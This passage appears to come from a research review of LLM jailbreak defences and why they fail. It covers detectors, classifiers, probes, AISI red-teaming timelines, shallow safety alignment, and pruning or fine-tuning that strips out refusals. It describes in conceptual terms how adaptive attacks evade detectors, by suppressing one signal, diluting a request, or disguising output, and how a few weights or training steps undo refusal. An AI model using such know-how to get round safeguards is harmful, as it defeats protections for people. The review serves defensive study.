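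Nasr and colleagues class circuit breakers as training against existing attacks. That label fits poorly, because Zou and colleagues trained on harmful outputs and used known attacks only to choose settings, but the classification doesn't affect the result. A more important limitation is that the study tested whether attackers with a large amount of computing power could break each defence, and did not measure how hard it was. Circuit breakers could therefore have made attacks take much more effort, even with a 100% success rate.

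These failures leave open whether jailbreaks share an internal step. The model may represent harmful text internally in many ways, and training may have covered only some of them. Or a few routes may avoid the shared step. Either could explain why a defence stops most existing attacks but fails when someone searches for a new one.

### A detector broken and rebuilt

Some defences read the model's activations without changing them. JBShield measures harmful content and signs of a jailbreak, and raises an alarm if both measurements pass their thresholds. Its developers reported that adaptive attacks based on GCG never succeeded against it on Llama-3-8B.

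In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) designed an attack specifically for the JBShield detector. The attack succeeded 40.6% to 53.4% of the time in five settings. These percentages exclude requests for which the search produced no candidate, so the highest rate represents 47 successes in 100 requests. A version of JBShield that also corrects the model's activations still let through 23.5% to 30.7% of attacks.

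In all five settings, the jailbreak measurement stayed above its threshold while the harm measurement nearly always fell below its own. Requiring both signals before raising an alarm helps avoid false alarms, but it also lets an attacker evade detection by suppressing only one. The attack kept working when the researchers recalibrated the detector with different amounts of data, so the fault lay in the rule requiring both signals, not in the thresholds.

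Derya and Sunar then built a replacement that measures how closely the activations align with the refusal direction at three layers and five token positions. This gives fifteen numbers per prompt. From 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts, they calculated the usual pattern for each group, and they measure how far a new prompt lies from each pattern with the Mahalanobis distance:

**distance = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)).**

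Here f is the prompt's fifteen numbers, μ is the group's average, and Σ describes how much the numbers normally vary and how they vary together. With a single number, the formula reduces to the difference from the average divided by the standard deviation. The detector flags a prompt that is unusually far from both groups. A plain harmful request is close to the harmful group, so the detector lets it through for the model to refuse. A GCG-type jailbreak has to weaken refusal while still looking normal at every layer, and these aims conflict.

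The new detector caught all 164 prompts built to defeat JBShield. When Derya and Sunar used full knowledge of the detector to adapt their attack, the best version succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as many search steps. This is one of the better results for a representation-level defence under adaptive attack, although it comes from one model and one family of searches.

However, the detector caught 58% of PAIR's attacks, compared with 77% for JBShield, and 72% of AutoDAN's, compared with 97%. PAIR's natural prose produces activations that resemble those of harmless prompts. The detector's threshold was also set to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts, far too many for a public chatbot. Lowering that rate to 1% reduced detection of the anti-JBShield prompts from 100% to 81%.

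### Filters on inputs and outputs

A simple word search solves the purple problem because every route ends in the same word, but a filter for weapons information has to judge meaning. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained two language models to do this, one for users' prompts and one for the protected model's answers. They started from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, which they call a constitution. Another model generated examples for each topic, and the researchers produced more by translating and rewording these and applying known jailbreaks. The output classifier updates its score with every token, so it can stop an answer partway through.

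The researchers offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that could get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give, and none answered more than five in full detail.

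Attackers targeted other parts of the system instead. Many of the highest-scoring reports exploited the automatic grading, for instance with very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected points. One apparent universal jailbreak relied on a bug that released up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

The prototype in this test also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues then built a system for chemical weapons that needed less computing power. It used 23.7% more than the model alone and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests, it reduced jailbreak success from 86% to below 5%, a ratio of about 0.05. Those tests included techniques absent from the training data and some attacks designed against classifiers. However, the system that withstood thousands of hours of human attack was the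 earlier prototype.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two weaknesses in the older design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless material, or get the model to disguise its answer so that the output classifier couldn't understand it without seeing the prompt. The output was a less reliable meeting point for exploit routes than it seemed, because the same harmful content can be written in many ways. Two such attacks also made the protected model less useful, cutting its score on a test of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% in one case and 32.3% in the other.

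The researchers replaced the pair of classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the prompt, and then reduced the compute it needed. In the final version, a probe first checks the model's activations, which the model has to compute anyway. Only the 5.5% of exchanges that look suspicious go to a separate language model, and the system combines the two scores. In the table, a jailbreak is high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

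| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Test queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost, older design = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, two classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

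The savings are clear, but the evidence for greater robustness is weaker. At the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The rewards and questions also changed between tests. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the earlier 0.38%, but their own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of that improvement came before the new techniques.

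Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions. Testers in the bounty programme also found none for the version with a small classifier followed by a larger one. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that version, but they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort.

The final design protects both meeting points, since the probe reads activations and the classifier reads text. Their mistakes overlapped less than those of two text classifiers, so an attack that evades one is less likely to evade the other. But the classifier checks only what the probe flags, so an attack that keeps the probe's score low enough never reaches the classifier.

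### Probes for Gemini

Google also uses probes in its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to distinguish from ordinary security work. Their best probes made about as many errors as a language model used as a classifier, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to a language model reduced errors further, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

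Probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. Suppose a probe scores each token, with positive numbers meaning harm, and averages the scores. If 100 harmful tokens score 5 and 9,900 harmless ones score −1, the average is −0.94 and the probe doesn't flag the prompt. Kramár and colleagues had more success with probes that use the highest score, or the highest average over a short stretch of text. This removes dilution as an easy way to hide a request, whichever length-based tactic an attacker uses.

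They state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues had reached a similar result with four other filters, on a related problem in which third parties use text to try to take control of a model. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the filters and 71% against the fourth. The search had access to each filter's confidence score, which ordinary users usually can't see. The attacks still got through when Nasr and colleagues combined several guardrails.

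### How long a universal jailbreak takes to find

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tries to break the safeguards of leading models and records how long it takes. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), its experts needed 40 times as much effort to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier. Computer Weekly reports that the time to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

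The increase applies only to some models and some kinds of request. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies attributes the increase to dedicated engineering. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* (2026) reports that AISI needed six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI couldn't confirm how well the final version worked.

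AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks in the next model, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing before release, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's safety documentation. OpenAI fixed the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar methods. Forkast, a news site, reports that OpenAI had also spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time searching for jailbreaks automatically.

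Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol in 1,500 attempts that didn't adapt to the model's responses. Both results can be correct, because a defence can stop almost every attack that people assemble from known parts and still fail against experts who study how it responds.

### Fewer routes, costlier routes or different ones

For an attacker who tries prompts at random, having fewer working routes is the same as having to search longer. If one attempt in 50,000 works, a success takes 50,000 attempts on average, and closing three quarters of the routes raises that to 200,000. Many routes can still remain. If there were 100 million combinations to choose from, a success rate of one in 200,000 would leave 500 that work.

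Real attackers learn from their failures, so they may find one of those 500 much sooner. None of these studies counted the routes into a model with equal effort before and after adding a defence, and a longer search can't show how many were closed. The evidence does show that defences make attacks harder. It is strongest for classifiers guarding a narrow topic such as biological weapons, where a successful attack used to take minutes and now takes hours or more of expert work. The attacks that still work sometimes make the model's answers worse.

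The weak point has also moved. Attackers of circuit breakers turned to longer conversations, and attackers of the first Constitutional Classifiers disguised the output. JBShield's replacement stopped the attack that had broken JBShield but missed more of PAIR's natural-prose prompts. Something similar happened when shortcuts were blocked in image classifiers, but here attackers usually had to work harder at the new weak point than at the old one.

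Once a jailbreak is public, others can copy it without searching for their own. Extra search time is therefore most useful if the developer can repair one jailbreak before someone finds the next. Suppose an expert needs six working hours to find a universal jailbreak and the developer needs 120 to release a patch. The expert can find 20 jailbreaks before the first patch is ready. If a better defence raises the search time 40-fold, to 240 hours, the developer can finish two patches in the time it takes to find one jailbreak. The developer could then keep up by patching one jailbreak at a time, even if thousands of routes remained undiscovered, as long as attackers didn't get faster at finding them.

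## What many routes show about the underlying disposition

A defence can make jailbreaks slower to find without changing what the model does once someone finds one. A long list of jailbreaks is consistent with at least three accounts of the model's underlying disposition, although some people take it as evidence that the model is strongly disposed to give harmful answers.

On hypothesis A, many separate mechanisms in the model produce harmful answers, and safety training has dealt with only some of them. On hypothesis B, one weak check determines whether the model refuses, and many inputs defeat it. On hypothesis C, safety training suppresses the model's earlier tendency to continue almost any text, but only in familiar situations.

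The table shows what each hypothesis predicts. Light retraining means fine-tuning on a few dozen or a few hundred examples, harmful or harmless, that don't include refusals.

| Test | A: many mechanisms | B: one weak check | C: suppression in familiar situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch for one route | Other routes keep working | Other routes weaken only if the patch strengthens the check | Routes similar to the patched one weaken |
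| Patch at a suspected shared point | Few other routes weaken | Nearly all routes weaken | Routes weaken as far as the patch makes new situations familiar |
| Ablation | Removing one mechanism leaves the others | Removing the check ends refusal everywhere | Removing the suppression brings back the earlier behaviour |
| Light retraining | Compliance returns for some kinds of request | Compliance returns unless the developer protects the check | Compliance returns quickly, even if known safety weights stay fixed |

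B and C can both be partly right. They differ mainly in what happens with an unfamiliar input. Under B the check still runs but gives the wrong result, while under C nothing triggers the suppression.

### The opening of a reply

The opening of a reply is the best-studied candidate for a familiar situation. In 2024, Qi and colleagues gave harmful instructions to a version of Llama-2-7B with no safety training, and it gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them. When the researchers started its replies with a short apology and refusal, the figure fell to 2.1%. A model without safety training can therefore continue a refusal, so safety training only has to supply the first few words.

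Light retraining quickly undid the safety training. Fine-tuning the safety-trained version on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates to the weights. The first few tokens of the reply changed most. When the researchers penalised large changes to the first five tokens, a full round of the same training left attack success at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty.

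They also wrote 256 training examples to patch the shallow opening. Many began with part of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal, which taught the model to recover after a bad start. Only the attacks in the top two rows of the table resemble those examples.

| Attack | Success before | Success after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply begun with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% | 0.07 |
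| Reply begun with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% | 0.08 |
| GCG, first test set | 36.5% | 18.4% | 0.50 |
| GCG, second test set | 65.6% | 19.0% | 0.29 |
| Changed sampling settings, first test set | 54.9% | 11.3% | 0.21 |
| Changed sampling settings, second test set | 84.3% | 1.0% | 0.01 |

Hypothesis A doesn't easily explain why a patch for one kind of attack also weakened two very different ones. But GCG attacks still succeeded half as often as before on one test set, so the opening of the model's response can't be the whole explanation. The patched model stayed almost as useful on ordinary requests, but it remained vulnerable to retraining on harmful examples.

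### Why training concentrates on early tokens

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains why this happens. In supervised fine-tuning, the pressure to raise a token's score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If a model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05, the pressure on that word is 0.95. Once the refusal has begun, the model might give the next word a probability of 0.98, which leaves a pressure of only 0.02, so training changes the opening and changes the rest very little.

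Lyu and colleagues prove that this concentration persists over many training steps if the later tokens of a refusal are nearly certain from the start. Real text is less predictable, and they count a probability of around 0.5 as high. At 0.5, the training pressure on a token is still half its maximum, so the theorem explains why the opening would change much more than later tokens, but not why later tokens would hardly change. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) suggests a further cause. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights behind them receive a training signal from many positions.

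If a model tends to continue whatever has just begun, it should be vulnerable later in a reply as well as at the start. To test this, Lyu and colleagues inserted a short harmful passage at a random position in a refusal and let the model continue. The attack succeeded more than 75% of the time on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B, sometimes after a long stretch of refusal. They then gave Llama-2 three kinds of extra training. The table shows the attack's success rate with 50-token harmful passages.

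| Extra training | Passage at the start | Passage at a random position |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Recovery from a harmful start | 9.0% | 22.3% |
| Recovery from a harmful passage anywhere | 11.0% | 3.4% |

Training on harmful starts cut the attack success rate at random positions to 0.28 of the rate after ordinary refusal training, so Lyu and colleagues seem too pessimistic when they say it transfers poorly there. Protection spread to a related situation but was weaker there, as hypothesis C predicts. Training on random positions also lowered GCG's success rate from 34.5% to 2.5% and PAIR's from 7.5% to 1.0%, although both attacks change only the prompt.

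Safety training doesn't have to be this shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a different order of training examples roughly tripled the total suppression of unsafe tokens in three models. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply, the suppression was 2.7 times as strong. *ShallowDefend* trains a model to assess a conversation and commit to a decision before replying, which moves much of the effect of training away from the opening words. But overwriting that decision still changes how safe the reply is, so attackers could target it.

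A model can also continue to detect harm after it has failed to refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes interrupting a harmful answer partway through, inserting the marker that normally opens the model's turn, and reading the activations at that marker. The signal of harm became clearer the further the answer had gone. Under hypothesis B, a check that misjudged the request should keep missing the harm, but here the signal was present and didn't stop the answer.

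### What safety training leaves in place

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined a simpler case in detail in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They trained GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, to prefer ordinary continuations of a text to toxic ones, and its average toxicity score on difficult prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

Each unit that produced toxic words has a key, which determines the activations it responds to, and a value, which makes certain words more likely. Training had hardly changed either. Instead, many tiny changes in earlier layers moved the activations away from the keys, so the units responded less. When the researchers made seven of the keys ten times as large, the units responded again and toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above the original level. This is a small-scale example of hypothesis C, though GPT-2 medium is far smaller than a modern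 chatbot and avoiding toxic words is a simpler task than refusing a request.

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) scored every weight in Llama-2 for its importance to refusals and to ordinary tasks, then selected those that mattered mainly for refusals. Removing less than 3% of the weights in the 7-billion-parameter model raised attack success from zero to over 90%, while the model kept most of its ability on ordinary tasks. This result is consistent with the single check of hypothesis B, but 3% of 7 billion is about 200 million weights, enough for many mechanisms.

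The retraining experiment by Wei, Huang and colleagues separates B from C better. They froze the weights most important for safety, then fine-tuned the model on harmless examples. With ten examples, freezing 67% of the weights reduced attack success from 53% to 23%. With 100 examples, attack success fell only from 94% to 89%. If refusal depended on one check in those weights, freezing them should have preserved it. They suggest that retraining creates new pathways around the old safety mechanism. The penalty used by Qi and colleagues may have worked better because it restricted what the model could output at the start of a reply, whichever weights produced it.

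A newer experiment counts against both A and the simplest version of C. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, searched for the weights that support harmful answers instead of refusals. They gave each weight the score

**score = weight × slope of the loss with respect to that weight,**

where the loss is high when the model finds the harmful answer unlikely. If a weight is 0.5 and the slope is −0.2, the score is −0.1, and setting the weight to zero raises the loss by about 0.1. A negative score therefore marks a weight that helps produce the harmful answer. The researchers removed the weights with the most negative scores, except those important for harmless tasks.

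Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's weights sharply reduced harmful answers under several kinds of jailbreak. In a model with 8 billion parameters, that is 40,000 to 80,000 weights. Weights identified from requests for malware also supported hate speech and instructions for physical harm, so these harms don't have fully separate mechanisms. Over-refusal explains part of the drop, since the edited models refused more harmless questions about finance. It doesn't explain all of it, because harmful answers also became much rarer when the researchers had disabled refusal, and the model often wrote incoherent text instead.

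In models without safety training, the researchers could hardly reduce harmful answers without a similar loss of general knowledge. Safety training therefore seems to change how a model produces harmful answers, not just hide an unchanged tendency. It doesn't erase what the model has learned, because brief fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the answers. The edited models could also still explain why a request was dangerous.

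Orgad and colleagues found something similar for emergent misalignment, the effect that made Dubiński and colleagues' models misbehave more widely after training on insecure code. Removing a few weights before such narrow training reduced misbehaviour elsewhere, and removing weights identified using one kind of bad example usually also helped with another. This is more direct evidence of a shared disposition than a count of jailbreaks, because the same weights affected behaviour in situations that had little else in common.

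Under Hypothesis C, retraining should be fast when it releases an ability the model already has and slow when it has to teach a new one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, describes models with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the original training data. The models remained resistant after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, while Llama-2's refusals broke down after six steps. The tests measured different things, so the ratio of steps means little, but the difference is in the direction C predicts.

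### Jailbroken models that keep their abilities

Some jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this decline at Anthropic with 28 jailbreaks, five sets of science questions and five Claude models. Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score. Opus 4.6, a much more capable model, lost 7.7% when it could reason at length before answering.

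Much of the difference came from encoded prompts, because the more capable models could decode text that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. Scores fell more on questions that required a lot of reasoning than on questions that required recall. One automated attack on Anthropic's separate classifiers reduced Opus 4.6's score by just 2%, and it got 92% to 100% of harmful test prompts past the classifier, depending on the model. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks to make a model less capable.

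The experiment shows that a capable model can answer disguised questions with little loss in performance. It doesn't prove that safety training leaves dangerous abilities intact, because the models also answered the science questions without a jailbreak, so safety training had not suppressed the abilities being tested. The result is compatible with all three hypotheses, since none of them requires an input to damage the model to get past its refusals.

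### Backup components

Self-repair is the best evidence for hypothesis A. When researchers ablate one component of a model, later components often partly compensate for the loss. If the mechanisms that produce harmful answers had backups like this, disabling one would leave others to produce them.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated whole attention layers in a model that was recalling facts, and found that another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages backups. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single attention heads and ordinary text. They defined

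**self-repair = change in the correct token's score − change in the ablated head's direct contribution.**

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token. Ablating the head changes its contribution by −0.5, but the score falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model makes up 60% of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in models of many sizes, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it was larger than the original loss. Perhaps 30% of it came from a step that rescales a model's activations. Removing an attention head makes the activations smaller, and the rescaling then amplifies whatever is left, so this part of the repair doesn't require a backup mechanism.

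Newer studies show that backups are easy to miss when heads are tested one at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examines eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small. When the researchers ablated heads individually, a backup had only a 60% chance of ranking as more important than another head. After they removed the main heads, the chance rose to 94%. The amount of backup also depends on the model. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) reports that ablating a group of heads in one model that handles images and text changed many of its answers. In 85.5% of those cases, ablating any single head would not have changed the answer. In another model, the figure was 35.3%.

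Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that anything switches on. They varied a main component's signal gradually while four models judged whether statements were true, and measured the contributions of later components. Over the normal range, most fitted a straight line:

**contribution = baseline + slope × strength of the main signal.**

A component with a baseline of 1 and a slope of −3 contributes −2 at full signal strength, opposing the answer, and 1 when the signal is gone, supporting it. The component follows the same rule throughout, but an ablation would make it look like a backup that had just started working. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative.

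*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that heads reducing their opposition account for only part of the compensation in GPT-2 XL. With ten heads ablated, other components supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 points of repair. Only tests at intermediate signal strengths could show whether those components switched on or had responded linearly all along. Ahmad and colleagues' account also covers little more than one true-or-false task, so neither explanation is settled.

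None of these experiments tested harmful answers, but Orgad and colleagues sharply reduced such answers by removing a tiny share of the weights. Any backups were too weak to restore them. Refusal also had little backup in models where ablating one direction disabled it. Coalson and Hong try to add backups for refusal through training. In each round, they remove every refusal direction found so far and train the model to refuse without them, which pushes it to develop another. So redundancy can protect refusals as well as harmful behaviour.

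### The inner misalignment argument

The online essay *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* argues from the steady supply of jailbreaks that current models are inner misaligned. A model is inner misaligned if it behaves well in training but internally pursues a different objective, which can show when conditions change.

1. Developers train models to refuse plainly harmful requests, and no one rewards them for complying.
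2. The models can tell that these requests are harmful, apparently even while jailbroken.
3. The rule against helping people cause serious harm is simple and common in the training data, and companies have strong reasons to enforce it.
4. After every patch, simple new disguises still work.
5. So the models have learned narrow substitutes for the rule, which match it in training and come apart from it elsewhere.

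The essay concludes that jailbreaks are evidence of inner misalignment and evidence against alignment by default, the view that capable models will come to share human values because their training data are full of them.

The premises support the fifth step fairly well. Qi and colleagues identify one such substitute, which is to begin the reply with an apology. But a model can fail to generalise without having a hidden objective. Jailbreaks would work on a model that refuses in familiar situations and otherwise continues the text. A model with a hidden objective should sometimes steer conversations towards it without being asked, whereas in a jailbreak the model gives attackers what they requested.

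The essay argues that jailbreaks aren't merely a robustness problem when models seem to know the rule and break it anyway. That behavior would suggest a competing motive in a person, but in a language model it may only mean that the jailbreak weakened refusal and left the separate harm signal that Zhao and colleagues found intact.

One commenter objects that a language model can produce many characters, and that only a character can be aligned or misaligned. On this view, a jailbreak that brings out a different character reveals nothing about the usual assistant. The essay's author replies that what matters is whether the whole system is safe, and that alignment by default should have made the good character hard to displace. This reply is a fair point against alignment by default, but it doesn't show that the model has a hidden objective.

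The same commenter argues that some jailbreaks deceive the assistant with a false story in which helping would be right, so the assistant is gullible but not badly motivated. Another participant doubts that most jailbreaks work this way, since some consist of gibberish that gives no reason to help. Nobody in the discussion gives figures for how common each kind is.

The number of possible inputs also weakens the inference from many jailbreaks to a model's underlying disposition. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens. If one in 10⁵⁰ of them worked, there would still be 10⁴⁴ working prompts, whatever the model's internal structure or values. One commenter cited a mathematical proof that a suitable prompt can make any possible behaviour almost certain, but withdrew the claim after rereading the paper. Another participant pointed out that cryptography also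 has inputs that defeat it, namely the correct passwords. It works because finding them takes too much computation.

### How much a count changes the odds

Bayes' theorem is a rule for calculating how far evidence should change someone's mind. It multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the chance of seeing the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Evidence changes the probabilities only if it is more likely under some hypotheses than others.

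Suppose someone initially thinks A, B and C are equally likely and treats them as the only options. Testers then find many routes. Next, a developer patches a point that the routes are suspected to share, and attack success on routes not used to build the patch falls by at least three quarters. The chances in the table are invented for illustration.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
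| Chance of a high count | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Probability after the high count | 33.3% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Chance that the patch transfers | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Probability after the patch transfers | 4.4% | 58.3% | 37.3% |

The high count changes each probability by at most two percentage points, while the successful patch makes A very unlikely. If the patch had failed to transfer, A would have risen only to 51%, because the developer might have patched the wrong point. B would have been at 15% and C at 34%.

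The result doesn't depend much on the exact probabilities assigned to a high count. If a high count had a probability of 0.90 under A and 0.60 under B, it would multiply the odds of A over B by only 1.5, while the successful patch multiplies the odds of B over A by 14. A count would be more informative if researchers could show that, for the same search effort, separate mechanisms lead to many more routes than a single weak check does.

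Transfer is less useful for telling B from C, but retraining can help. Suppose compliance returns quickly when the model is retrained, even though the developer has kept the known safety weights fixed, and that the chance of this is 0.3 under A, 0.2 under B and 0.8 under C. Following the successful patch, this result would raise the probability of C to about 70% and lower that of B to 27%.

Multiplying the chances like this assumes that the tests are independent given each hypothesis. Qi and colleagues' patch and Wei, Huang and colleagues' retraining experiment both used Llama-2 chat models, so a peculiarity of those models could have affected both results. Together, the two results are therefore weaker evidence than two equally good experiments on unrelated models would be.
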